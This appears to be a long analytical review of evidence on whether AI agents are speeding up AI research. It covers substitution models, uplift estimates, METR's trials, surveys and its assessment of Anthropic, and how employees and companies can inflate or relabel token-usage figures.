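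In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, and the labs used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this suggests that compute and labour are good substitutes, with a σ of 2.58.

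However, researchers may need experiments close in size to the best models, and these require more compute as the models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted compute this way, they estimated σ at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. Both estimates assume that research compute was always a third of training compute at every lab, and both could be wrong if that ratio changed much. The best available estimates are therefore consistent with either almost no ceiling or a very low one.

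Newer economic models have different bottlenecks. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a shortage of human labour, experiment compute, inference compute or training compute can limit progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another, some of which only people can do. The share that only people can do shrinks as AI improves, so a lab could gain little from agents for a while and then gain a lot.

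Research output is also only part of AI progress, since models improve when labs train them with more compute. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, the acceleration is:

acceleration = 2/3 × research output + 1/3

The Cobb-Douglas results for OpenAI then become an overall acceleration of about 1.7 at *q* = 1 and 1.1 at *q* = 0.1.

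Redwood gives labour a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5. With that weight, doubling overall progress would take about 5.3 times the labour, because algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. METR's Thomas Kwa uses the same weight but gets about 3.5 times, mainly because Kwa's figure is for doubling research and development progress alone, without the separate contribution from larger training runs. The weight is also a guess, and Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling overall progress would take about 21 times the labour at a weight of 0.3 and about 3.7 times at 0.7.

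### Working backwards from faster progress

We can also start from the acceleration and work out how much labour it implies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does this for Anthropic, where METR found that capabilities had recently been improving about twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not involved in that assessment. The argument has three steps:

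1. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or roughly four to nine times.
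3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra's guess is an uplift of about ten.

The tenfold figure is a serial uplift, as if Anthropic's researchers had ten days for each day that passed outside. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and most of the uncertainty comes from the squaring. The range of four to nine falls to about 3.5 to 7.4 with Redwood's weight of 0.55, and to about 2.7 to 4.8 with a weight of 0.7.

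Extra compute would also lower the estimate. If Anthropic's experiment compute is now double what it would have been on its earlier trend, half as much labour is enough, which is a multiple of 2 to 4.5 before accounting for diminishing returns. This is plausible because Anthropic's spending on compute for purposes other than serving customers grew about fivefold in a year.

If σ is 0.5 and compute stayed on trend, no amount of labour could have made algorithms improve even twice as fast. So if agents did cause the acceleration, either labour substitutes for compute more easily than a σ of 0.5 implies, or agents have made each experiment more useful.

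### Working forwards from code

Kwa starts instead from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, a Cobb-Douglas model gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83, even if AI helps only with coding.

The uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work (σ). Suppose σ is 0.5. Once coding became easy, researchers would spend more of their time on other things, so they could merge eight times as much code only if they coded about 23 times as fast as before. They would spend 17% of their time coding, and the uplift would be 2.75. If σ is 2, they would spend 83% of their time coding at 4.8 times the old speed, and the uplift would be 2.91. The two uplifts are close because coding speeds up more when σ is low, but extra code is then worth less.

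AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

The share of time spent coding makes more difference. In the simple model, the uplift falls from 2.83 to exactly 2 if that share is a third instead of half, and below 2 if it is any smaller. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. If AI also makes the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift with a half share rises to about 3.2.

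Kwa accepts that the true uplift could be below two if much of the extra code is wordy, barely useful or written for fun. Some data on wordiness comes from METR's early-2025 trial, in which ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the wordiness factor at Anthropic is 1.83, the eightfold rise is 4.4-fold after adjusting for it, and the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08.

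Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about half of the rise, since AI was probably already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. That figure rose to 5.8 in early 2026 and then to eight. But if the code is 1.83 times as wordy and half of what remains after correcting for that is useless, useful code has risen only 2.2-fold, and the simple model gives an uplift of about 1.5. Kwa thinks effects that large are unlikely and settles on an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

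Kwa's estimate is for the second quarter of 2026 and Cotra's is for the autumn. If both are right, the uplift at Anthropic roughly quadrupled in about five months. That would be remarkably fast, so at least one of the estimates is probably wrong by a fair amount.

### Trials and surveys

Controlled trials avoid most of these assumptions, but the best-known ones are too old to describe today's agents. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do a randomly chosen subset of their tasks with AI and the rest without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

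METR began a larger trial that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall and 25% for the developer who gained most.

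Even that 25% is far from a doubling, but many of the tasks where AI would have helped most were missing from the data. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers also found it hard to report their hours when they did something else while an agent worked. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the speedup.

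A newer study design gives all participants AI but varies the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This design doesn't require anyone to work without AI, and because the task is fixed, participants can't withhold awkward ones. However, the pilot measures the gain from one model to another, not the total gain over having no AI. It also covers only one task, which has a clear measure of success.

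Surveys report much larger gains from AI than the developer trials do. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. We would expect speed to rise more than value if people use AI for many quick tasks that matter little.

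Even the answers about value may be too high. In the early-2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points. METR also looked closely at seven people who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about these errors, reported the smallest gains of any group.

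Anthropic staff reported an uplift of about fourfold from the model Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Redwood objected that Anthropic had not explained what the question meant or how seriously people had answered it. Redwood guessed that the serial uplift was about 1.55-fold. A true fourfold uplift would have cut its median estimate of the time until AI fully automates coding from four years to about 1.3 years.

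The wording of such a question can easily produce a gap this large. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a set of best guesses for early April, suggests that people naturally consider how long their current work would take without AI. That might be three to 20 times as long, because they have moved towards work that suits AI. If they were instead asked how much faster they would have to work without AI to be equally happy, the answer for engineering might be about 1.6 times. The paper's estimate for overall AI progress is a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because engineering is only one part of research and labour is only one input.

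By autumn, according to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about twelvefold. Cotra is surprised by how closely this matches the tenfold estimate. But if staff were still overstating the uplift as much as Redwood thought they were in spring, the true uplift would be about 4.6-fold. METR recommends asking managers and productivity researchers instead, and asking about value rather than speed.

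### The budget at which people become the better buy

Giving every agent hour the same value is a simplification, because an agent's first hours on a problem are often worth more than its later ones. METR measures this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than agents. METR plots how much an agent improves something against total spending, including tokens and experiment compute, and does the same for people, counting their wages. The horizon is the spending level where the two lines cross. An agent with a $3,000 horizon is more cost-effective than a person on a $1,000 job, but less so on a $10,000 job.

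METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Based on interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounds to $2,500. It then had agents try to improve on a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds.

After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents' horizons were between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the results. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but at $2,500 per 1% of speedup, a $3,000 horizon corresponds to a training speedup of only about 1.2%.

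Running an agent ten times won't give a lab ten times the gain, even if the agent beats a person at $1,000. METR's explanation is that an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has found those, further runs add little, while a person can go on to harder ones. On a single problem, doubling the number of agent-workdays would less than double the agents' contribution, and the *q* in the formula would fall as use grew.

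But a lab has many problems, and agents could take the cheap improvements from each. They may also do better with a person's help, which METR's runs did not allow. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's setup gave the agents constant access to a lot of chips. METR thinks a more efficient setup would cut costs without changing the horizons dramatically.

In a September evaluation published in November, METR (2026) judged the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it performed strongly on a limited-budget version of the speedrun. The horizons of a few thousand dollars are therefore probably out of date.

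### Choosing better experiments

Agents can also get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments well. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight research problems, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate coding agent, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use 40 hours on a single H100 chip. The baseline for each problem was the best attempt by any of 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits without AI help in designing experiments.

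The main measure is how much less compute a model needs than the expert to reach the same score. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no similar acceleration.

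In the production models, better choices have the same effect as more experiment compute. If σ is 0.5, raising *K* from 1 to 2.3 lifts the ceiling on output from 2 to 4.6. With labour at 4.1 times its original level, the same increase in *K* raises output from 1.61 to about 2.9. That would be a very large gain, but it assumes that the factor of 2.3 applies to a lab's real research and that its researchers would otherwise choose no better than the experts in the test.

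The real gain is probably smaller, because the problems in the test had clear scores and needed only one chip, while much of a lab's research has no clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a version of four of the problems that hid the scoring method, and Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. This comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, since the experts could see their scores, and with only four problems the drop was not statistically significant.

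Tokens may be able to replace some experiment compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient at a 53% higher total cost, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain. If the effect is real, a lab short of chips for experiments could gain by spending more on agents' reasoning, although that reasoning would also need chips.

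None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, and most combined or tuned known methods. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so the test provides little evidence about whether people are more original. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so the model could make about 32 attempts for the price of one expert attempt.

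People had chosen the eight problems, and models seem weaker at choosing problems. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on pairs of proposals that researchers had compared. Fable 5 picked the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write research proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests measure agreement with human researchers, so a model would score badly for a good idea that nobody else had.

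## What did an outside assessment find when it looked inside Anthropic?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal research data for eleven weeks. METR concluded in its 5 November assessment that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. METR called its access unprecedented, so this is the best test so far of whether a lab's internal data can reveal acceleration.

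### What METR could see

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage, and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. It also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and forecasts for a future model.

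Outsiders normally date a model by its public release, but METR could use the day it became available to most of Anthropic's employees. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) considers this one of the most useful details in the assessment. A model can help with research for months before customers see it, and Anthropic never releases some models, so internal dates let METR put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

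METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. The check could have provided outside evidence on the kind of figures Anthropic had published for one week in July.

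METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyse data. It also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### One scale for models and tests

No single benchmark covers the whole period, because tests that were hard in 2024 are too easy for current models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this with item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, both on the same scale. In a common version of the formula, a model with capability *C* should get this score on a benchmark with difficulty *D*:

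score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

The value *s* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *s* is 0.1 and the difficulty is 150, a model at 140 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 73%. But a model at 180 should score 95% and one at 190 should score 98%, so ten more points of capability would raise the score by only about three percentage points. METR notes that models are increasingly reaching the top of Anthropic's benchmarks.

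Fitting the formula to all the known scores gives every model a number, even those tested on only some of the benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Anthropic's internal version, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic combines its data with Epoch AI's public scores, but the two sets overlap too little for AECI scores to be directly comparable with public ones.

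To look for a change of pace, an analyst plots the scores against time and fits one straight line before a break date and another after it. The acceleration is the second slope divided by the first. METR places the break in October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which presents several redrawn versions of METR's graph, gives a recent slope of about 29 points a year. METR's main estimate of the acceleration is 1.9, which implies an earlier slope of about 15 points a year.

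### How firm is the estimate?

The estimate of 1.9 times the old pace has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had in the previous two.

The interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, partly because the earlier slope is uncertain. The acceleration would be 2.4 if that slope was 12 points a year instead of 15, and 1.6 if it was 18. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

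Epoch AI's public scores give some support to that worry. Anthropic's best score rose by 7.5 points between October 2024 and February 2025, when the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 4.8 points over the next seven months. These scores are noisy, however. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is six points wide, which equals nearly five months of progress at 15 points a year.

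According to Brinsa, METR's interval covers only the noise in individual scores. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of which models to include and from an assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks. That assumption matters because the scale has no natural unit. We can observe that a model has started to solve harder problems, but the number of points it gains depends on how far apart we think the easy and hard problems are.

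METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis choices. If the earlier slope is held at 15 points a year, the past year's progress would be about 17 to 44 points. METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone can't rule out an acceleration too small to matter much.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case the true acceleration is probably lower than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including their models could distort the comparison.

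METR based its overall judgement that the pace had roughly doubled on AECI and other evidence. Most of the team agreed, but not everyone, and METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

### A jump or a faster trend?

A single large improvement could also explain much of the rise. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a big advance on Claude Opus 4.6. Progress should have since returned to its old rate if that was a one-off jump, but the faster progress should continue if the trend itself became steeper.

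Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could make a case for the jump. The scores from Anthropic's newer internal models were still useful for this question, because adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change more plausible.

Both explanations can be partly true. According to dprkay, METR's data contradicts the explanation that there was a jump alone, but a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. In that case, the lasting acceleration is closer to 1.6 than to 1.9. The internal models may also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. Two of them share dates with public models and differ from them by less than two points, so dprkay suspects that each pair is two versions of one underlying model.

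AECI may also miss the abilities that matter most for research automation. Anthropic's August risk report describes an internal model, Model 2, that scored only 1.5 AECI points above Claude Mythos 5, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it did far better than Mythos Preview, which had scored 54.8%. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic deliberately left Model 2 without a broad set of skills because it was meant for internal use. If labs build more models like this, their ability to automate research could grow much faster than a general index suggests.

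### How much of it was due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra progress, AI alone would produce an acceleration of 1.8 if the overall acceleration is 2, or about 1.3 if it is 1.4, the lower estimate. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on it.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the usual reason for models to improve faster, as the cause of the acceleration. It is much more confident about this than about what did cause it. Whether compute growth sped up is one of the few questions that compute data can answer quite directly. If Anthropic's training compute grew at the same rate before and after October 2025, that growth could explain steady progress but not a change of pace.

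METR's finding is about training compute, so it doesn't rule out Tadepalli's argument that research compute, which includes chips for experiments, explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

The people METR interviewed gave more than one explanation. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR gave little weight to the twelvefold gain that staff reported in their own work. That figure came from informal Slack polls where people voted with emoji reactions.

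METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a specific one, that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace didn't increase then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025, even on the public index, and neither lab has sped up twice.

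This explanation is plausible because the same change seems to have been enough without much help from agents. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that, of several ways to fit the trend since 2023, separate lines for reasoning and other models fit best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But other curves also fit well, and labs changed several things around the same time, so Epoch AI does not give a precise rate or credit any single change.

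The timing is a problem for nostalgebraist's account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, so the account only works if Anthropic took until late that year to scale up the training behind that ability. METR's finding on training compute also fits the account poorly but doesn't refute it, because Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while the total kept growing at the old rate, or used the same amount more effectively.

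Both accounts allow that something other than AI may have caused much of the fast progress in late 2025. They differ over why progress was still fast a year later. METR thinks AI was the main reason by then. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking so, among other material.

For now, the acceleration seems to come mainly from people who get more done with AI. METR does not think AI was doing the research by itself, and understood that it could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could do so soon.

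### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still say where it had relied on redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. METR could not describe key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

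Compute and usage data play only a small part in the public case. The 1.9 figure comes from benchmark scores, and the compute data serves to rule out one explanation. METR also had data on AI usage, but it published no calculation of acceleration based on that data. Usage may have contributed more to the redacted analysis.

Such data could help check whether the parts of research where agents did the most work also sped up the most. For example, if agents had taken over much of the work on reinforcement learning but little of the work on pretraining, and progress sped up only in reinforcement learning, that would be good evidence that agents caused the speedup. METR had metrics for both stages, but it published no figures on acceleration or AI's contribution for individual stages of training, so readers can't tell whether the data fit this pattern.

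Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is believable, since competitors would value an estimate of how fast a lab's algorithms are improving or of what is holding the lab back, but that is also the information a reader most needs. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

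The redactions should not have biased METR's conclusions, because METR reached them with the full evidence and could state the main ones freely. They mostly affect how much of the argument a reader has to take on trust:

- **That progress sped up:** outsiders can partly check this, because Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025 also shows up in public scores.
- **That it roughly doubled:** the published analyses are consistent with this, but also with much less.
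- **That AI caused most of it:** this depends almost entirely on METR's judgement.

Seeing the missing evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to combine it. Another group with the same access could have reached a noticeably different figure.

METR's relationship with Anthropic is another reason for some caution, because METR concedes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It still criticised the redactions, writing that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. It also published a critical companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning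 threshold by July.

### Reactions

Cotra, who used this assessment as the starting point for calculating the labour uplift at Anthropic, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. If AI is already doubling the pace of progress, better AI should increase it further, and Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, much sooner than most outside researchers had projected.

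This is more worrying because METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. The absence of an obvious bottleneck is also weaker evidence than a measured trend, because a limit may not be visible until a lab reaches it.

Mowshowitz thought the result was grim but not surprising, and changed his views only slightly. The labs had been saying much the same in public, and Anthropic had put its speedup at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz was more surprised that others had expected so little. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

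How much someone should change their forecast therefore depends on what they expected before. Someone who expected 1.2 and trusts METR should change it a lot. For someone who already believed Anthropic's statements, the assessment mainly adds confirmation from a group that does not sell AI models, though this confirmation is only partly independent because METR worked from data that Anthropic produced.

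Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant but points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. METR makes the same distinction, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The acceleration might be limited to "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" ones that are harder to define.

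This limitation matters for research automation because research includes messy tasks, such as choosing a research direction. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so we expect models to improve fastest on the kind of task that AECI measures. Progress on messy tasks could have been much slower than twice the old rate, or could have sped up for different reasons.

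Data from other labs gives some reason to expect a gap. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, the time horizons implied by benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

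A gap of that size does not by itself contradict METR's assessment, because performance on messy work could start much lower and still improve twice as fast as before. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predict. If the same is true at Anthropic, its benchmark scores overstate how much faster its models are improving at real research. Neither of Naam's datasets comes from Anthropic, though, and METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by publishing time horizons for the work its researchers delegate, from before and after October 2025.

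## How can usage figures be inflated, hidden or misread?

METR could compare Anthropic's usage data with test scores, interviews and the company's own analyses, but most people see only the few figures that a lab chooses to publish. Employees can inflate those figures by running agents for show, and a company can choose definitions that suit it. Even if neither happens, token counts can rise for technical reasons while the amount of work stays the same.

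### Employees who pad their numbers

In April 2026, the news site The Information reported that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard of the company's heaviest AI users. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes how "Claudeonomics", named after Anthropic's Claude, tracked more than 85,000 employees and gave the top 250 titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the company average. Some employees left agents running for hours just to raise their count, a practice called "tokenmaxxing".

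The leaderboard was unofficial, but employees had reasons to care about their numbers. Meta had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and its new review system offered the best performers bonuses of 200% or more. Meta also tracked token use in that system, as one of hundreds of measures, according to 龙's Chinese-language news report *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*. In July, 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that it used token dashboards, among other data, to decide whom to lay off (Fortune, 2026).

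In *The Pulse*, a software industry newsletter, Gergely reports what Meta engineers told him about the waste. They said many developers were running an agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result, and that people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work. One engineer blamed some outages on carelessly generated code. Gergely values the 30-day token total at $900 million at Anthropic's API prices, but thinks Meta may have paid closer to $100 million after discounts. At the $5 per million tokens that Munis uses, the total would be about $300 million.

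The leaderboard came down within two days of the news. Meta says this was the employee's own decision. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, warned staff that month that token use did not measure impact, but he had earlier praised an engineer who spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens, saying "Keep doing it. No limit." By June, Meta expected its internal AI use to cost billions of dollars in 2026. It announced caps on use and a central dashboard to flag unusual spending, according to 卜 in *亚马逊之后，Meta也限制AI使用量了！*. In September, Meta announced that it would not judge engineers' impact by token counts, and told managers to look at the quality, speed and difficulty of the work. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* notes that Meta was encouraging staff around the same time to try Hatch, an unreleased agent that uses more tokens than ordinary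 coding tools.

Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, connects this kind of behaviour to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. Engineers who have no reason to think about their token count use tokens only to get something done, so a high count is a fair sign that someone is giving agents a lot of work. Once the count can earn them a title or perhaps a bonus, the easiest way to raise it is to give agents work that nobody needs. The token count is still accurate, but it becomes a much worse guide to useful work.

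Employees can inflate their token use even without an official reward. Amazon told staff that token use would not affect their reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway. One Amazon employee told 404 Media about cheating on a similar leaderboard after managers complained of too little AI use. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely about asking an agent questions that the documentation already answered, and having it build prototypes only to throw them away. Salesforce staff can look up what any colleague spends, and many developers work out the average and spend slightly more.

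The Salesforce habit of aiming just above the average would distort a figure like OpenAI's median the most. If most people do this, the typical figure rises, and they have to aim higher the next month. A few very heavy users can greatly increase a company's total, but they hardly move the median. OpenAI also has an employee leaderboard, according to Munis. That doesn't show that its researchers pad their numbers, and padding would not explain why they now post fewer requests for technical help.

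Padding distorts a trend only if its share of the total changes. Suppose a lab's tokens triple from 100 to 300 units while padding grows from 10% to 40% of them. Useful tokens have then only doubled, from 90 to 180 units. After a crackdown like Meta's, the total could fall even if agents were doing more useful work than before.

One way to detect padding is to divide tokens by accepted results, such as code changes that pass review or experiments that a team decides to build on. Padding raises this ratio because it adds tokens without adding results. After closing its leaderboard in May, Amazon similarly began to track "normalised deployments", which the Miami Herald describes as a measure of AI-assisted code that ships. Employees can still game this measure by shipping trivial changes or splitting one change into several.

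Reading the agents' logs also helps to detect padding. The Meta engineers said the waste was obvious to anyone who looked at the prompts, and Shopify's head of engineering asks the biggest spenders what they are working on. But these checks are better at catching absurd requests than plausible ones. A question the documentation could have answered looks like ordinary research help, and an AI classifier would probably record the answer as a success. Padding could therefore raise a lab's published success rate along with its token count.

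### Why a company might overstate or understate

Companies also have reasons to want high numbers. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are telling investors that they use up their AI chips as fast as they install them, according to Roytburg, and heavy use by their own staff helps make that true. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June, and Anthropic published its prospectus in October. Customers see usage figures too. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in a post about how customers spend more as they find more value in its products. High usage may also attract recruits, since many researchers would like agents to do the tedious parts of their work.

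Suppliers have an interest in making heavy use seem normal. Nvidia sells the chips that produce many of the tokens engineers use, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

In other situations, a lab would prefer low numbers. High numbers might trigger burdensome precautions under its own safety policy. OpenAI has said it will slow or stop development of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and that companies should have to track progress towards self-improving AI. Regulators might respond to alarming figures with stricter rules. Rivals could also learn from the figures which parts of research AI agents now do well, and OpenAI says it weighs openness against protecting proprietary information.

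A lab could respond to both kinds of pressure by giving customers large usage figures and giving regulators a modest estimate of how much faster its research is going. Both could be accurate, because usage can grow much faster than research progress. But someone who saw only the usage figures would get a very different impression from someone who saw only the estimate.

### How a company could shift its figures

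There is no public evidence that a frontier lab has deliberately distorted its usage data, but it would not be hard to do. The simplest way is to change who counts as a researcher. If a lab has 600 researchers who each use $1,000 worth of tokens a day and 400 support staff who each use $100, the average is $640 when the lab counts everyone and $1,000 when it leaves out the support staff. A new definition could therefore raise the figure by 56% with no change in usage.

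A reorganisation can have the same effect even if no definition changes. In March 2026 Meta set up an applied AI department that soon had about 6,500 engineers and product managers, many of them transferred against their wishes. They mainly write puzzles and coding challenges and test models to produce training data, according to 张 in *Meta从“催着用AI”变“管着用AI”，扎克伯格承认犯错*. Meta could reasonably count these people as AI researchers or leave them out, and the choice might greatly change its average use per researcher.

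A lab could also relabel internal inference. Meta could count all staff use of Hatch before its release as product testing, even when someone is using the agent for research. It could count some of that use as training, because records of people working with agents can help train the next model. One long-serving Meta engineer suspects that collecting such records was the real purpose of the leaderboard. If a lab uses 12 units of compute for internal inference and relabels 8 of them as testing, its reported internal inference falls by two-thirds. Its total compute, cloud bill and power use stay the same, so outsiders would see nothing unusual in them.

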